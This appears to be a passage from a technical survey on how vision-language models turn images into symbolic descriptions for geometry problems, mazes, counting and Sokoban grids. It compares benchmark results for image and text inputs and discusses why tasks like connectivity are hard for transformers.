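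Writing in the solver's notation is a separate skill from solving the problems. Kimi K2.5 solved 82.9% of the problems when it answered directly, but only 28.5% when it wrote formal statements for the solver without special training.

*Euclean* uses messages from the Lean compiler in the same way. In a test of 960 attempts at 30 problems, repair increased the share of statements that compiled from 26.5% to 48.4%. But compiling shows only that a statement is well formed. Graduate students judged five compiling statements for each of 180 harder problems. The first statement matched the original problem for 48.9% of the problems, and at least one of the five did for 73.3%.

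Adding proof sketches reduced the number of statements that compiled from 500 to 480. But when people compared the results for the 30 problems, the version with sketches was the only correct one on seven, and the version without them was the only correct one on three. The two measures can diverge because the compiler often accepts a statement that lacks a condition on the order of points, so adding the condition doesn't increase the number that compile.

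*GeoReform* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from wrong answers instead of error messages. In its tests, GPT-5 writes the relations, and a smaller model solves the problem from the image, the text and these relations. Among 200 Geometry3K problems, adding relations corrected 28 of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers but made 13 correct ones wrong. In one case, unneeded angle relations led the model away from a simple solution based on the diagonals of a parallelogram.

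GeoReform therefore revises the instructions for writing relations. In each of up to 20 rounds, a model examines failures from a batch of 32 training problems and proposes new instructions, which the system keeps only if they improve the score. The three methods differ in what triggers a revision and what they measure, so their gains are not directly comparable:

| Method | Trigger | What changes | Measure | Before, % | After, % |
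|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | solver's report | one statement | correct answers | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| Euclean | compiler's message | one statement | statements that compile | 26.5 | 48.4 |
| GeoReform, with Qwen3-VL-2B | wrong answers | instructions for all statements | correct answers | 42.0 | 56.0 |

The final GeoReform instructions tell GPT-5 to name the figures and list a few useful properties of each. This addresses VDLM's weakness, because the solver no longer has to discover that four sides are equal. On rhombus problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 100% with these relations and 76.9% with those from Inter-GPS. A score of 76.9% corresponds to 10 out of 13, so the group may be very small. GPT-5 may also be doing part of the smaller model's reasoning by listing the properties.

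### Consistent but wrong readings

A solver checks a statement against its own rules and has no access to the figure. If a text recognizer reads the length x + 1 as x1, or the line label b as 6, the solver receives a different problem that may be just as consistent. Li and colleagues found both errors in systems that rely on separate text recognition. Attaching an angle label to the wrong angle can have the same effect.

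In the competition problem, a small misreading may be enough to change the answer. If D is placed between A and B, the conditions are still well formed and consistent, and a solver would correctly derive 13. A prover can show that the altered statement is false if someone already knows that the answer should be 11. This check is possible in training, where the answers are available, but not for a user with a new problem.

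A stronger prover exposes some faults. *Euclean* reports a test of the theorem prover Aristotle on 100 of the paper's machine-written statements. Aristotle proved 25, and 19 were neither proved nor refuted. The other 56 were ruled out because they were false, had obvious translation errors that made them trivial, or had concrete counterexamples.

False equalities are especially hard to catch because they can let a solver return an answer when it would otherwise fail. Suppose adjacent sides AB and BC of a parallelogram are labeled 10 and 12, so the perimeter is 44, but the parser misses the 12. The solver then cannot find the perimeter. If the parser also adds AB = BC because the sides look equal, the solver returns 40 without any warning.

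Comparing the formal statement with the coordinates would catch some of these errors. If the statement puts D between A and B but the drawing has A in the middle, the conflict is obvious. Even a rough sketch usually gets the order of the points right. The comparison would not catch the false equality, because the measured sides agree with it.

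## Tracing paths and counting from coordinates

Even when a description gets every relation right, a model may need many steps to reach the answer, and an error in any step can make the answer wrong. Solving mazes and counting are common examples. The coordinates of a maze's walls contain everything needed to solve it, but the model has to combine them to find out whether there is a way through.

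### A maze with one inner wall

Suppose a maze has two rows and two columns of cells, each 100 pixels wide and high. Apart from the outer frame, the description lists one wall, from (100, 0) to (100, 100). The task is to get from the top left cell to the top right cell, which are (0, 0) and (0, 1) if cells are named by row and column, counting from 0.

The solver first has to work out which neighbouring cells are connected. There are four borders inside the maze:

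| Cells | Border between them | Wall on it? | Border |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (100, 0) to (100, 100) | yes | closed |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (100, 100) to (100, 200) | no | open |
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 100) to (100, 100) | no | open |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | (100, 100) to (200, 100) | no | open |

Mistakes are easy to make here because the wall is vertical but blocks a horizontal move, and because cell names and pixel positions list their two numbers in opposite orders.

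The solver can then use breadth-first search, which visits cells in order of their distance from the start:

1. Start at (0, 0). The only open border leads to (1, 0), so put (1, 0) on the list of cells to visit.
2. Visit (1, 0). One open border leads back to the start and the other to (1, 1), so add (1, 1).
3. Visit (1, 1). Its other open border leads to (0, 1), which is the goal.

Tracing these steps backwards gives the route: down, right, up. This is the shortest route because the search reaches nearer cells before more distant ones.

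Real descriptions don't always list one wall per border. A single wall from (100, 0) to (100, 200) would close two borders, but a program that looks for a wall with the same endpoints as each border would treat both as open. A wall from (100, 0) to (100, 50) covers only half a border and leaves a gap. So the program has to check whether walls cover the whole length of each border.

### How the work grows

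A maze with $n$ rows and $n$ columns has $2n(n-1)$ inner borders. That makes 4 for the example, 12 for a 3 × 3 maze, 60 for a 6 × 6 maze and 760 for a 20 × 20 maze. If a model judges each border correctly with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets them all right is:

$$p^{\,2n(n-1)}$$

With $p=0.99$, this is 96% for the example, 89% for 3 × 3, 55% for 6 × 6 and about 1 in 2,000 for 20 × 20. Many mistakes are harmless because they are far from the route, so the formula overstates the risk. But a single mistake can change the answer. If the description of the small maze omits its wall, the answer becomes a single move to the right. If it adds a wall from (0, 100) to (100, 100), that wall seals off the start and there is no route.

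The search also gets longer, and the model has to keep track of which cells it has visited. Showing that no route exists takes the most work, because the solver must explore every cell it can reach from the start.

In 2024, even very small mazes were difficult. Wang and colleagues tested their system, which supplies PVD text, on 100 mazes of each size. The percentages of correct solutions were:

| Model | Input | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 |
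|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | image | 28 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | image | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | description | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-4 with a code tool | description | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-4V | image and description | 60 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | image and description | 61 | 34 |

A 2 × 2 maze without loops or sealed-off cells always has exactly one inner wall, so only four layouts are possible. With so few layouts, 46% is a poor score. The description helped more on the larger mazes, although its prompt also listed the steps for solving them.

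Part of the difficulty was working out the layout. In a preliminary experiment, models had to write out a maze's structure. GPT-4V, working from the image without special training, scored 27% for the connections between cells. Vicuna scored 54% after fine-tuning on the traced SVG, which is still far too low for a reliable search.

### Why connectivity is hard for both routes

Connectivity is hard for many kinds of network to detect, whatever form the input takes. A model with a visual encoder may therefore fail to find the way round the wall in the small maze, even though a person sees it at once.

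In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied a device that adds up weighted evidence from many small detectors and compares the total with a threshold. They proved the classic result that if each detector covers only a limited part of the picture, no choice of weights lets the device tell connected figures from disconnected ones.

A simple version of the argument uses three long horizontal lines, one above another. At the left end, a short bar joins the middle line to either the upper line (U) or the lower line (L). A bar at the right end does the same. The figure is in one piece only if the two bars go to different lines, because otherwise one line is left on its own. No detector covers both ends, so the total $s$ consists of a part that depends on the left bar, a part that depends on the right bar, and a constant. It follows that:

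$$s(U,U)+s(L,L)=s(U,L)+s(L,U)$$

The totals for the two connected figures on the right-hand side should each reach the threshold, while those for the two disconnected figures on the left-hand side should each fall short. The left-hand sum would then be smaller than the right-hand sum, which contradicts the equation.

This proof covers only devices that add up local evidence once. Networks with more layers can pass information along a line, but they need many layers or repeated passes to carry it far. Linsley and colleagues tested this in 2018 with Pathfinder, a set of pictures in which a network must decide whether two dots lie on the same dashed curve. Networks that processed the picture once, layer by layer, had more trouble as the curves got longer. A small recurrent network, which updates the same layer repeatedly, did much better. In *Long Range Arena*, a set of tests from 2020, transformers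 received similar pictures as a row of pixels, and none did better than guessing on the largest version. Other kinds of network have since solved it, so the failures reflect the designs and training methods used rather than a limit on all networks.

Most current language models are also transformers, which process all the tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A maze can be treated as a graph, with cells as nodes and open borders as connections. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) explains that, under common conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can decide in one pass whether two nodes are connected for graphs of every size. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the corresponding result for graphs whose connections run both ways, as in a maze, assuming that TC⁰, a class of shallow circuits that can imitate such transformers, cannot solve this problem. Nobody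 has proved that assumption, so the limit is likely but not certain.

The number of layers does not have to grow very fast. A model can start from the cells that are one move apart, combine those links to find the cells two moves apart, and then double the distance again. In the small maze, the first doubling links (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the second links (0, 0) to (0, 1). *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that $d$ layers are enough for a graph with $n$ nodes if:

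$$18+2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil\le d$$

By this formula, 22 layers are enough for the four cells of the example and 38 for the 576 cells of a 24 × 24 maze. This means only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites evidence that the task is harder for transformers to learn as graphs grow, although leading models are almost perfect on small ones.

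Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit if there are enough of them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length is still too few for graphs with one-way connections, again assuming standard conjectures. But *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites a proof that $T$ steps are enough to reproduce any circuit of size $T$. A breadth-first search of a maze is well within what this allows, provided the model does not run out of space or make a mistake.

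All of this applies to image input too, because visual encoders also have a fixed number of layers. In a picture, neighbouring cells appear side by side, but nothing marks two distant cells as connected, so the model still has to follow the path between them.

### Solving maze pictures in words

Recent models do much better at mazes when allowed to reason at length. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested models on MazeBench, which has 110 computer-generated maze images. The model has to give the exact moves of a shortest route or report that there is no route. On the core set of 100 mazes, with grids from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13, GPT-5.5 solved 15 with reasoning switched off, 92 with low reasoning effort and 96 with medium effort.

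Eight of the 15 mazes that the model solved without reasoning had almost no walls and a straight route to the goal. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that the model failed at planning rather than vision. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because mazes with so few walls do not test whether a model can detect walls.

In their visible reasoning, the models commonly write the picture out as a grid, row by row, then try routes in words, backing up whenever they meet a wall. This is easiest to see in Claude models, whose outputs include the reasoning. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is more indirect, mainly that its score rose sharply with reasoning effort. A prompt that prohibited both grids and step-by-step search did not produce a more visual method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out the rows anyway, and GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes instead of 19.

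If a model searches in words, its success depends on the grid it writes down. Claude Opus 4.6 described a 5 × 5 maze as 7 × 7, an 8 × 8 maze as 10 × 10 and a 9 × 9 maze as 11 × 11, adding two rows and two columns each time, as if it had counted the frame as cells. The 9 × 9 maze had no solution, but the model then gave a 14-step route that went through walls.

Rodríguez Salgado confirmed the importance of this step by giving two models the correct grid as text:

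| Model | Input | Reasoning effort | Solved, out of 100 | Tokens per solved maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | image | low | 31 | 13,189 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | text grid | low | 90 | 2,285 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | image | none | 6 | 14,313 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | text grid | low | 80 | 3,222 |

The comparison for Opus 4.7 is cleaner because only the input changed. For Sonnet 4.6, the reasoning setting also changed, but that cannot explain the gain, since at low effort it solved only 2 mazes from the images. These models could evidently search a maze, and their main problem was turning the picture into a correct grid. *Lost in the Grid*, which gives models mazes both as images and as text, also attributes most of the loss with images to difficulty locating cells in the grid.

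Reasoning also made GPT-5.4 better at identifying mazes with no route. Without reasoning, it classified 25 of the 28 unsolvable mazes in the core set as solvable. With medium reasoning effort, it misclassified 6.

GPT-5.5 with medium effort solved four of ten 20 × 20 mazes. Three of those four had no route, so it found a correct path in one of the seven solvable mazes. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to search outgrowing the token budget, and two of the answers did reach the output limit. In three other cases, the model gave the right path length, but the scoring program rejected its path. The benchmark accepts at most 50 shortest paths per maze, whereas even an empty 5 × 5 grid has 70 from corner to corner. Some of the rejected paths may therefore have been correct, although dense walls make that many shortest paths less likely.

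### Lists of connections and character grids

Once the open borders are known, there are several ways to write them down. An adjacency list for the small maze needs three lines:

```
(0,0) <--> (1,0)
(1,0) <--> (1,1)
(1,1) <--> (0,1)
```

The wall appears only as a missing line. A character grid needs room for the walls, so one way to write the same maze takes five rows of five characters, with S for the start and E for the end:

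```
#####
#S#E#
#.#.#
#...#
#####
```

People usually prefer the grid, but the list is easier for a language model to follow because it can find the next cell by looking for a matching name. In the grid, vertical neighbours are some way apart in the text, and the route takes six steps between characters, compared with three between cells in the list.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, compared the two formats on 50 mazes of each size from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the percentages of correct paths were as follows, with the adjacency list first and the grid second:

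| Model | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86 / 34 | 80 / 16 | 42 / 14 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78 / 26 | 60 / 8 | 24 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 / 30 | 40 / 14 | 24 / 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 / 32 | 24 / 16 | 8 / 12 |

Three of the four models did far better with the list of connections than with the grid, and GPT-5-mini did about equally badly with both. The list's advantage depended on step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt simply asked for the path, Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 8% of the 5 × 5 mazes from the list and 34% from the grid. A list of connections is convenient for searching but doesn't show roughly where the goal is, so it may be a worse basis for a guess.

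The scores are probably a little low in both formats. A path counted as correct only if it matched the reference solution, and the mazes contained loops, so a model could find another valid route and be marked wrong.

Some models can use character grids. Opus 4.7 solved 90 of the MazeBench mazes from grids of up to 13 × 13, though it is a stronger model than those Li and colleagues tested and was using a reasoning mode. Their results suggest that weaker or cheaper models need a format that leaves them less to work out.

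They also found that a model trained on small mazes did poorly on larger ones. They trained T5, a small language model, on 8,000 mazes of one size and tested it on others. After training on 5 × 5 mazes, it solved 81% of new 5 × 5 mazes but 9% of 9 × 9 mazes. When trained on 9 × 9 mazes instead, it solved 54% of the 9 × 9 mazes.

### Larger mazes and unusual walls

The maze tasks in *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) require a list rather than a route. The model must list every marked point reachable from a starting point, or every coloured wall whose removal alone would connect two separated points. An answer counts only if the list is exactly right, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

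GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 99.3% of the questions on 6 × 6 mazes, compared with 98.3% for people, but 42% on mazes from 12 × 12 to 24 × 24. The larger mazes have long, winding routes, and every route that affects the answer on a 24 × 24 grid has at least 110 moves. There are no human scores for the larger mazes, so it is unclear how much people's accuracy would drop.

Other models were much weaker. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 60% on the small mazes and 6% on the large ones. GPT-5.5 scored 5% and 12%, far below its 96 out of 100 on MazeBench. One difference is that the small mazes in MindTopo contain diagonal walls, which block the way, and partial walls, which do not. Ge and colleagues also limited answers to 2,048 tokens. GPT-5.5 had used about 2,100 tokens per maze on MazeBench with medium effort, so the limit may have cut its search short.

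An analysis of wrong answers by Gemini-3.1-Pro and InternVL3.5-241B supports both explanations. On the two kinds of maze question, flat mazes and floor plans of furnished houses, the models misread the picture in 53% of the failures, for example by treating cells as connected despite a wall between them. In another 41%, they gave no usable answer, mostly because InternVL's output was cut off.

Ge and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on the small mazes, which raised its score only from 9% to 14%. The same kind of training, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the score on questions about knots from 11% to 80%. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model can learn visual patterns that recur from one knot to the next, while a maze requires it to trace connections across the whole scene. The gain on mazes may also have been small because the fine-tuning examples contained only final answers,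 which gave the model no practice in writing down a search.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the images with symbolic descriptions for two of the weaker models. On 100 maze questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite went from 21% to 27% and InternVL3.5-241B from 10% to 7%. These changes are too small to mean much. Gemini scored 36% in a control that kept the mazes' visual style but removed their structure, so its scores on this task were clearly either unstable or open to shortcuts.

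The result contrasts with Opus 4.7's 59-point gain on MazeBench. A correct description removes errors in reading the picture, but it can help only a model that can search the description and has enough tokens to do so.

### Counting the points in a box

Counting looks easier than solving a maze because each item can be checked separately. Suppose a box has corners at (40, 40) and (140, 120), and a description lists the centres of six dots. A dot is inside if its x is between 40 and 140 and its y is between 40 and 120:

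| Dot | Centre | x in range? | y in range? | Inside? | Count so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (60, 60) | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| B | (100, 110) | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| C | (135, 50) | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| D | (150, 80) | no | yes | no | 3 |
| E | (90, 130) | yes | no | no | 3 |
| F | (30, 100) | no | yes | no | 3 |

The answer is 3, and finding it takes up to four comparisons for each dot. As in the maze, each step is easy, but a long list gives many chances to lose one's place.

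A wrong total can have several causes. If the tracing software discards dot A as a speck, the count falls to 2. If dot B is a ring and the software traces its inner and outer edges as separate circles, the description contains it twice and the count rises to 4. If the model checks only the y-coordinate of dot D, it wrongly counts the dot as inside and also gets 4. The total can be correct despite such mistakes, because a missing dot and a duplicate cancel out.

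Dot size can matter too. If dot C has a radius of 8, its right edge is at x = 143, outside the box, although its centre is inside. The question or prompt has to include a rule for whether such a dot counts.

These causes need different corrections, so it helps to compare the list of items with the picture as well as checking the total. Missing items require a more sensitive extraction program. Duplicates can be merged if their centres are very close, but this may also merge real dots that overlap. Better reasoning over the same list will fix only the containment errors.

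Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 sometimes failed to count the objects inside a given box, even when the description was adequate. Their closest test of counting was NLVR, a set of true-or-false statements about shapes in boxes. The statements combine counting with position and logic, so the scores do not measure counting alone. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 68% from the description and 72% when it also had a code tool. GPT-4o scored 81% from the image and 86% from the image and description together. The image was the better single input here, unlike in the larger mazes.

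A newer comparison, in MindTopo, produced a much larger gap. Its sheep task shows numbered sheep among fences and asks, for example, how many cannot escape or which enclosure holds the most. A sheep's position relative to a fence is not enough to answer this, because the fence may have a gap, so the task combines counting with the connectivity problem of a maze. The results on 100 questions, in per cent, were:

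| Model | Image | Question without the image | Symbolic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 61 | 56 | 9 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 28 | 23 | 4 |

Both models did almost as well without the picture, so most of their success with it probably came from guessing common answers. They did much worse with a description of the scene than with no information at all. They may have tried to calculate the answer from the coordinates instead of guessing, and then made mistakes or run out of tokens. The comparison therefore shows that the models had a serious problem using the descriptions, but it doesn't show much ability to use the images.

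People scored 96% on the easier level of the sheep task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59% from the images. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found significant failures even with much simpler pictures. Each image contained between 1 and 20 objects of up to three kinds, and the only shapes used were triangles, squares and circles.

### What graphs, code and tallies need

An explicit graph saves the model from working out which cells are connected. To write one, a program needs the position of every wall and cell, as well as the start and the goal. Cells may not be the right units, because a diagonal wall cuts a cell in two, so someone can enter one half without being able to reach the other. To compute the correct answers for MindTopo, Ge and colleagues divided each cell into four triangles and searched those. A description that records only which cells are neighbours would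 not show that a wall divides a cell.

Planning several moves ahead can be too hard for a model even with an explicit description of the situation. In a MindTopo puzzle about rearranging blocks, symbolic input raised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score from 13% to 47%. Its score stayed at zero in two other puzzles, one about connecting pipes and the other about separating coloured areas with one line.

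A program can take over the search itself. With the connections in `links`, which lists the neighbours of each cell, a breadth-first search in the programming language Python takes only a few lines:

```
came_from = {start: None}
queue = [start]
for cell in queue:
    for neighbour in links[cell]:
        if neighbour not in came_from:
            came_from[neighbour] = cell
            queue.append(neighbour)
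```

If `came_from` contains the goal when the search ends, following its entries back to the start gives a shortest route. Otherwise, there is no route. The program keeps an accurate record of visited cells and searches a 24 × 24 maze in a fraction of a second.

It depends completely on `links`. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a code tool raised GPT-4's score on 3 × 3 mazes only from 19% to 26% and made no difference on 2 × 2 mazes. A program can easily search such small graphs, so most of the remaining failures must have come from an inaccurate description or from errors in turning the walls into connections. They also tested ViperGPT, a system in which GPT-4 writes programs that call other vision models. It solved 3% of the 2 × 2 mazes and none of the larger ones, which they attribute to the vision models' inability to read basic shapes well enough.

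Code has the same strengths and weaknesses in counting. One line is enough for the six dots:

```
sum(40 < x < 140 and 40 < y < 120 for x, y in dots)
```

This rules out containment errors, but it will count a duplicate dot twice and cannot count a missing one. In ActiveVision, the benchmark of realistic scenes discussed earlier, an agent failed similarly when it applied the right formula to an incomplete network.

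A program can also check a model's answer. Checking a 30-move route takes only 30 lookups in the list of connections, and with a correct list, this check would have caught the 14-step path through walls. Checking a claim that no route exists requires a full search, so the program may as well solve the maze itself.

When no code is available, the model can keep a written record as it goes, such as a list of visited cells in a maze. *VeriWorld* (2026) tested a related aid in mazes that the model sees from the inside, one view at a time. When the software added a log of positions to the images and allowed several moves per turn, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 46% to 79%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 87%. GPT-5.2's gain is encouraging but not conclusive, because each score covers only 13 to 15 mazes and the rise is about five mazes. When the models could make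 only one move per turn, the log again helped GPT-5.2, but Sonnet 4.6 did worse with it.

A model can keep a record of the objects it counts as a list of coordinates. *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports that vision-language models count better when they give the position of every object before the total. Another prompt in the paper has the model write a numbered list with a short identifier for each object, so the last number is the count. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), the model points to one object at a time and describes its colour and shape before moving on, which should make repeats easier to notice.

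These methods build a small symbolic description of the image to answer one question. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) compares a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning and a list with exactly one point at the centre of each object. A practical advantage of the list, whatever the total, is that someone can draw the points on the picture and see which objects have none and which have two. Checking only that the list's length matches the model's answer can miss errors, because an object left off the list will also be missing from the total.

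## Comparing text and image input to find the failing stage

A model can give a wrong route or count because it misread the picture, misapplied a rule or made a mistake in the search, and the answer alone does not show which. One way to find out is to give the model the same problem as an image and as text, compare the scores, and then test each step towards the answer separately.

### Pairing the inputs

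Two benchmarks from 2024, IsoBench and SpatialEval, presented identical problems in both forms, and models often did better with the text. Such a gap shows that something goes wrong with the image, but not at which step. In November 2026, *Lost in the Grid* introduced GridProbe, a benchmark that also tests the intermediate steps. It measures the gap on each task $s$ as the visual cost:

$$\Delta_{\text{vis}}(s)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{text}}(s)-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{img}}(s)$$

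The text and image versions of a problem must contain the same facts. One way to check this is to have a person solve some of the problems from each version alone. A person given only the table for Javadov and colleagues' networks would soon notice that it lacks the colours marking the source and the sink. The instructions must also match, which they did not in VDLM's maze test. GridProbe changes only the sentence that describes the input format.

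GridProbe's main game is Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto goals but cannot pull them. A tiny level could look like this as text:

```
######
#@$.G#
#....#
######
```

Here # is a wall, @ the player, $ a box and G the goal. With rows and columns counted from 0, the player is at [1, 1] and the box at [1, 2]. GridProbe's five kinds of question, applied to this level, would be:

| Stage | Question | Answer |
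|---|---|---|
| Recognition | What is in the marked cell? | a box |
| Location | What are the row and column of the marked cell? | [1, 2] |
| Single step | What happens if the player moves right? | the player goes from [1, 1] to [1, 2] and pushes the box |
| Tracking | Where is the player after each of the moves right, down, left? | [1, 2], [2, 2], [2, 1] |
| Planning | Which moves solve the level? | right, right |

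The separate questions matter because a model can misread the level and still give a correct plan. Suppose it places the box one cell too far right, at [1, 3]. It will wrongly predict that the player's first step is an ordinary walk, but it will still answer "right, right", which also solves the real level.

### What GridProbe found

*Lost in the Grid* tested seven models on 225 Sokoban levels and on 240 to 480 items for each of the other stages. For planning, a model either gave all its moves at once or gave up to three at a time and then saw the updated board. The table shows four of the models, with the percentage correct from text first and from images second:

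| Stage | GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 98.3 / 94.3 | 99.6 / 100.0 | 75.8 / 44.2 | 27.5 / 62.1 |
| Location | 99.2 / 89.7 | 100.0 / 97.0 | 83.3 / 23.3 | 81.2 / 29.6 |
| Single step | 98.2 / 99.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 81.0 / 50.0 | 28.7 / 28.7 |
| Tracking | 86.7 / 87.9 | 99.2 / 100.0 | 60.4 / 43.1 | 2.9 / 1.7 |
| Planning, all moves at once | 66.2 / 61.8 | 80.0 / 82.2 | 8.9 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
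| Planning, with updates | 85.3 / 81.3 | 84.0 / 87.1 | 32.4 / 5.8 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved about as many levels from images as from text. With updates, GPT-6.1 scored 4.0 points lower with images than with text and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3.1 points higher, but neither difference was clearly different from zero. Their main weakness was planning. Of the 140 games they failed with updates, 131 ended in deadlock, meaning a push had made the level unsolvable. GPT-6.1 also did worse as the number of boxes grew, with both text and images.

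Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's largest drop from text to image input was in locating cells, where it scored 60 points lower. These errors carried over to the next stage. In 78% of its wrong single-step answers from images, the model also gave the wrong starting position, so it was applying the rule to a misread board.

Three further results suggest that its difficulty was in counting rows and columns. Printing coordinate labels along the border raised its accuracy at locating cells to 75.4%. Without labels, it was right 40.4% of the time on 6 × 6 boards but only 8.8% on 12 × 12 boards. Almost half of its wrong answers were one cell off. The labels also raised its success at Sokoban with updates from 5.8% to 18.7%.

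Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and three other open-weight models scored below 40% on the single-step questions, even when the input was text. A model that never predicts a blocked move can score at most 40%, because three of the five equally common outcomes are blocked moves. *Lost in the Grid* classifies the four models' main weakness as applying the rules.

That label needs qualifying. When the prompt left out the board and stated what the two cells ahead of the player contained, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored 98.3%, and two of the other models scored 96.3% and 89.0%. These three models knew the rules but could not find the relevant cells in the grid. The text-only Qwen3-8B scored 85.7% on the same questions with reasoning switched on and 22.3% with it off, so the models may have failed partly because they answered without reasoning first.

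### Reading the visual cost correctly

A model that reads images poorly can still show only a small drop in accuracy when images replace text. The drop cannot exceed the text score, which is already low if the model fails at planning. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to give all its moves at once, it solved only 8.9% of the Sokoban levels from text, and its accuracy dropped by 7.6 points with images. On GridProbe's mazes, which need less planning, it solved 84.4% from text with updates, and the drop was 37.7 points. InternVL3.5-8B solved at most 5.3% of the Sokoban levels in any setting, but with updates it solved 65.8% of the mazes from text and only 8.9% from images.

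A model can also do better with the image than with the text. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct named the contents of a marked cell correctly in 62.1% of the images but only 27.5% of the text grids. A text grid removes the need to interpret pixels, but the model still has to keep track of positions in a long row of characters. The comparison therefore measures how much harder the image is than one particular text format. Most of the models that Li, Zhu and colleagues tested on mazes did much better with a list of connections than with a character grid, so the choice of text format can considerably change the gap between text and image results.

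A small drop in score on the whole task can hide a weakness that the task rarely exposes. GPT-6.1 lost 9.5 points when it had to locate cells in the Sokoban images. On maze boards drawn in flat colours without grid lines, it located only 43.3% of cells correctly, and coordinate labels raised its accuracy to 88.8%.

### Testing the diagnosis by training

If a model's main weakness is reading the board, then training it to read boards should also improve its play. *Lost in the Grid* tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with 20,000 questions about the contents and positions of cells. The training changed only the vision module, which consists of the visual encoder and the connector, and left the language model as it was. The percentages correct were:

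| Task | Image, before | Image, after | Text, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 23.3 | 90.8 | 83.3 |
| Single step | 50.0 | 89.3 | 81.0 |
| Tracking | 43.1 | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Sokoban, all moves at once | 1.3 | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| Sokoban, with updates | 5.8 | 20.4 | 32.4 |
| Mazes, all moves at once | 13.8 | 67.1 | 48.9 |

Every later stage improved, although the training contained no questions about moves, no Sokoban solutions and no mazes. The language model had not changed, so better reading of the image is the only plausible source of these gains. In Sokoban, most failures still ended in a deadlock, so planning had become the main obstacle.

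A model's accuracy with text input is not an upper limit on its accuracy with images. In the maze experiment, the trained model solved 67.1% of the mazes from images and 52.0% from text.

Two other experiments support the diagnosis. Training the language model on 8,000 solved Sokoban levels did not help. With updates, the success rate for image input stayed at about 5%, and the rate for text input fell from 32.4% to 18.7%.

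The other experiment used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but failed the single-step questions even with text input. After the board-reading training, it located every cell correctly in the images, but its single-step score stayed at 20.7%, about the level of guessing. Training on single steps in text raised its single-step score to 98.7% with text but only to 44.7% with images. With both kinds of training, it reached 84.3% with images. It then failed at tracking, scoring 1.5%, and solved no levels.

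Fixing one stage may therefore not improve the final score until the next stage works too. The probes show whether the fix succeeded even when the score has not changed.

### Does the encoder lose the detail?

Finding the failing stage does not explain why it fails. A model may locate cells badly because the encoder's vectors no longer contain their positions, or because the language model cannot use the positions that the vectors contain. Giving a model the correct grid, as Rodríguez Salgado did with MazeBench, or a better description, as in PARA, does not show which of these is the cause, because it bypasses the encoder.

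The earliest evidence, from Wang and colleagues' 2024 probes of LLaVA, suggested that the encoder was the failing stage. A simple classifier could not compare the lengths of two lines, but this does not prove that the detail was gone, because a more complex classifier might still find it.

GridProbe's training runs give a more direct test. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the board-reading training adjusted the language model instead of the vision module, and the model went from locating 11.2% of the cells to locating all of them. The encoder's vectors must therefore already have contained the positions, at least for boards of this kind. Retraining the vision module worked for the Thinking model too, so a successful repair does not show which part was originally at fault, because either part can be adjusted to suit the other.

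### Characters and squares

Models are often much better at locating characters in an image than at locating other marks. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) made two images of each of 15 grids, all 15 × 15 cells. One image used hash signs for filled cells and dots for empty ones, and the other showed filled cells as black squares on white, without grid lines. Three models released in late 2025 and early 2026 had to copy out each grid.

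The main score was F1, which combines the share of marked cells that were really filled with the share of filled cells that the model found:

| Model | Characters, F1 in % | Squares, F1 in % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 |

The scores for squares are even worse than they look, because a model that marked every cell as filled would have scored about 42%. On average, 60 of the 225 cells were filled. The models did better on the sparsest grids. Gemini averaged 68% on the first five, but on denser grids it produced repeated L-shapes unrelated to the picture.

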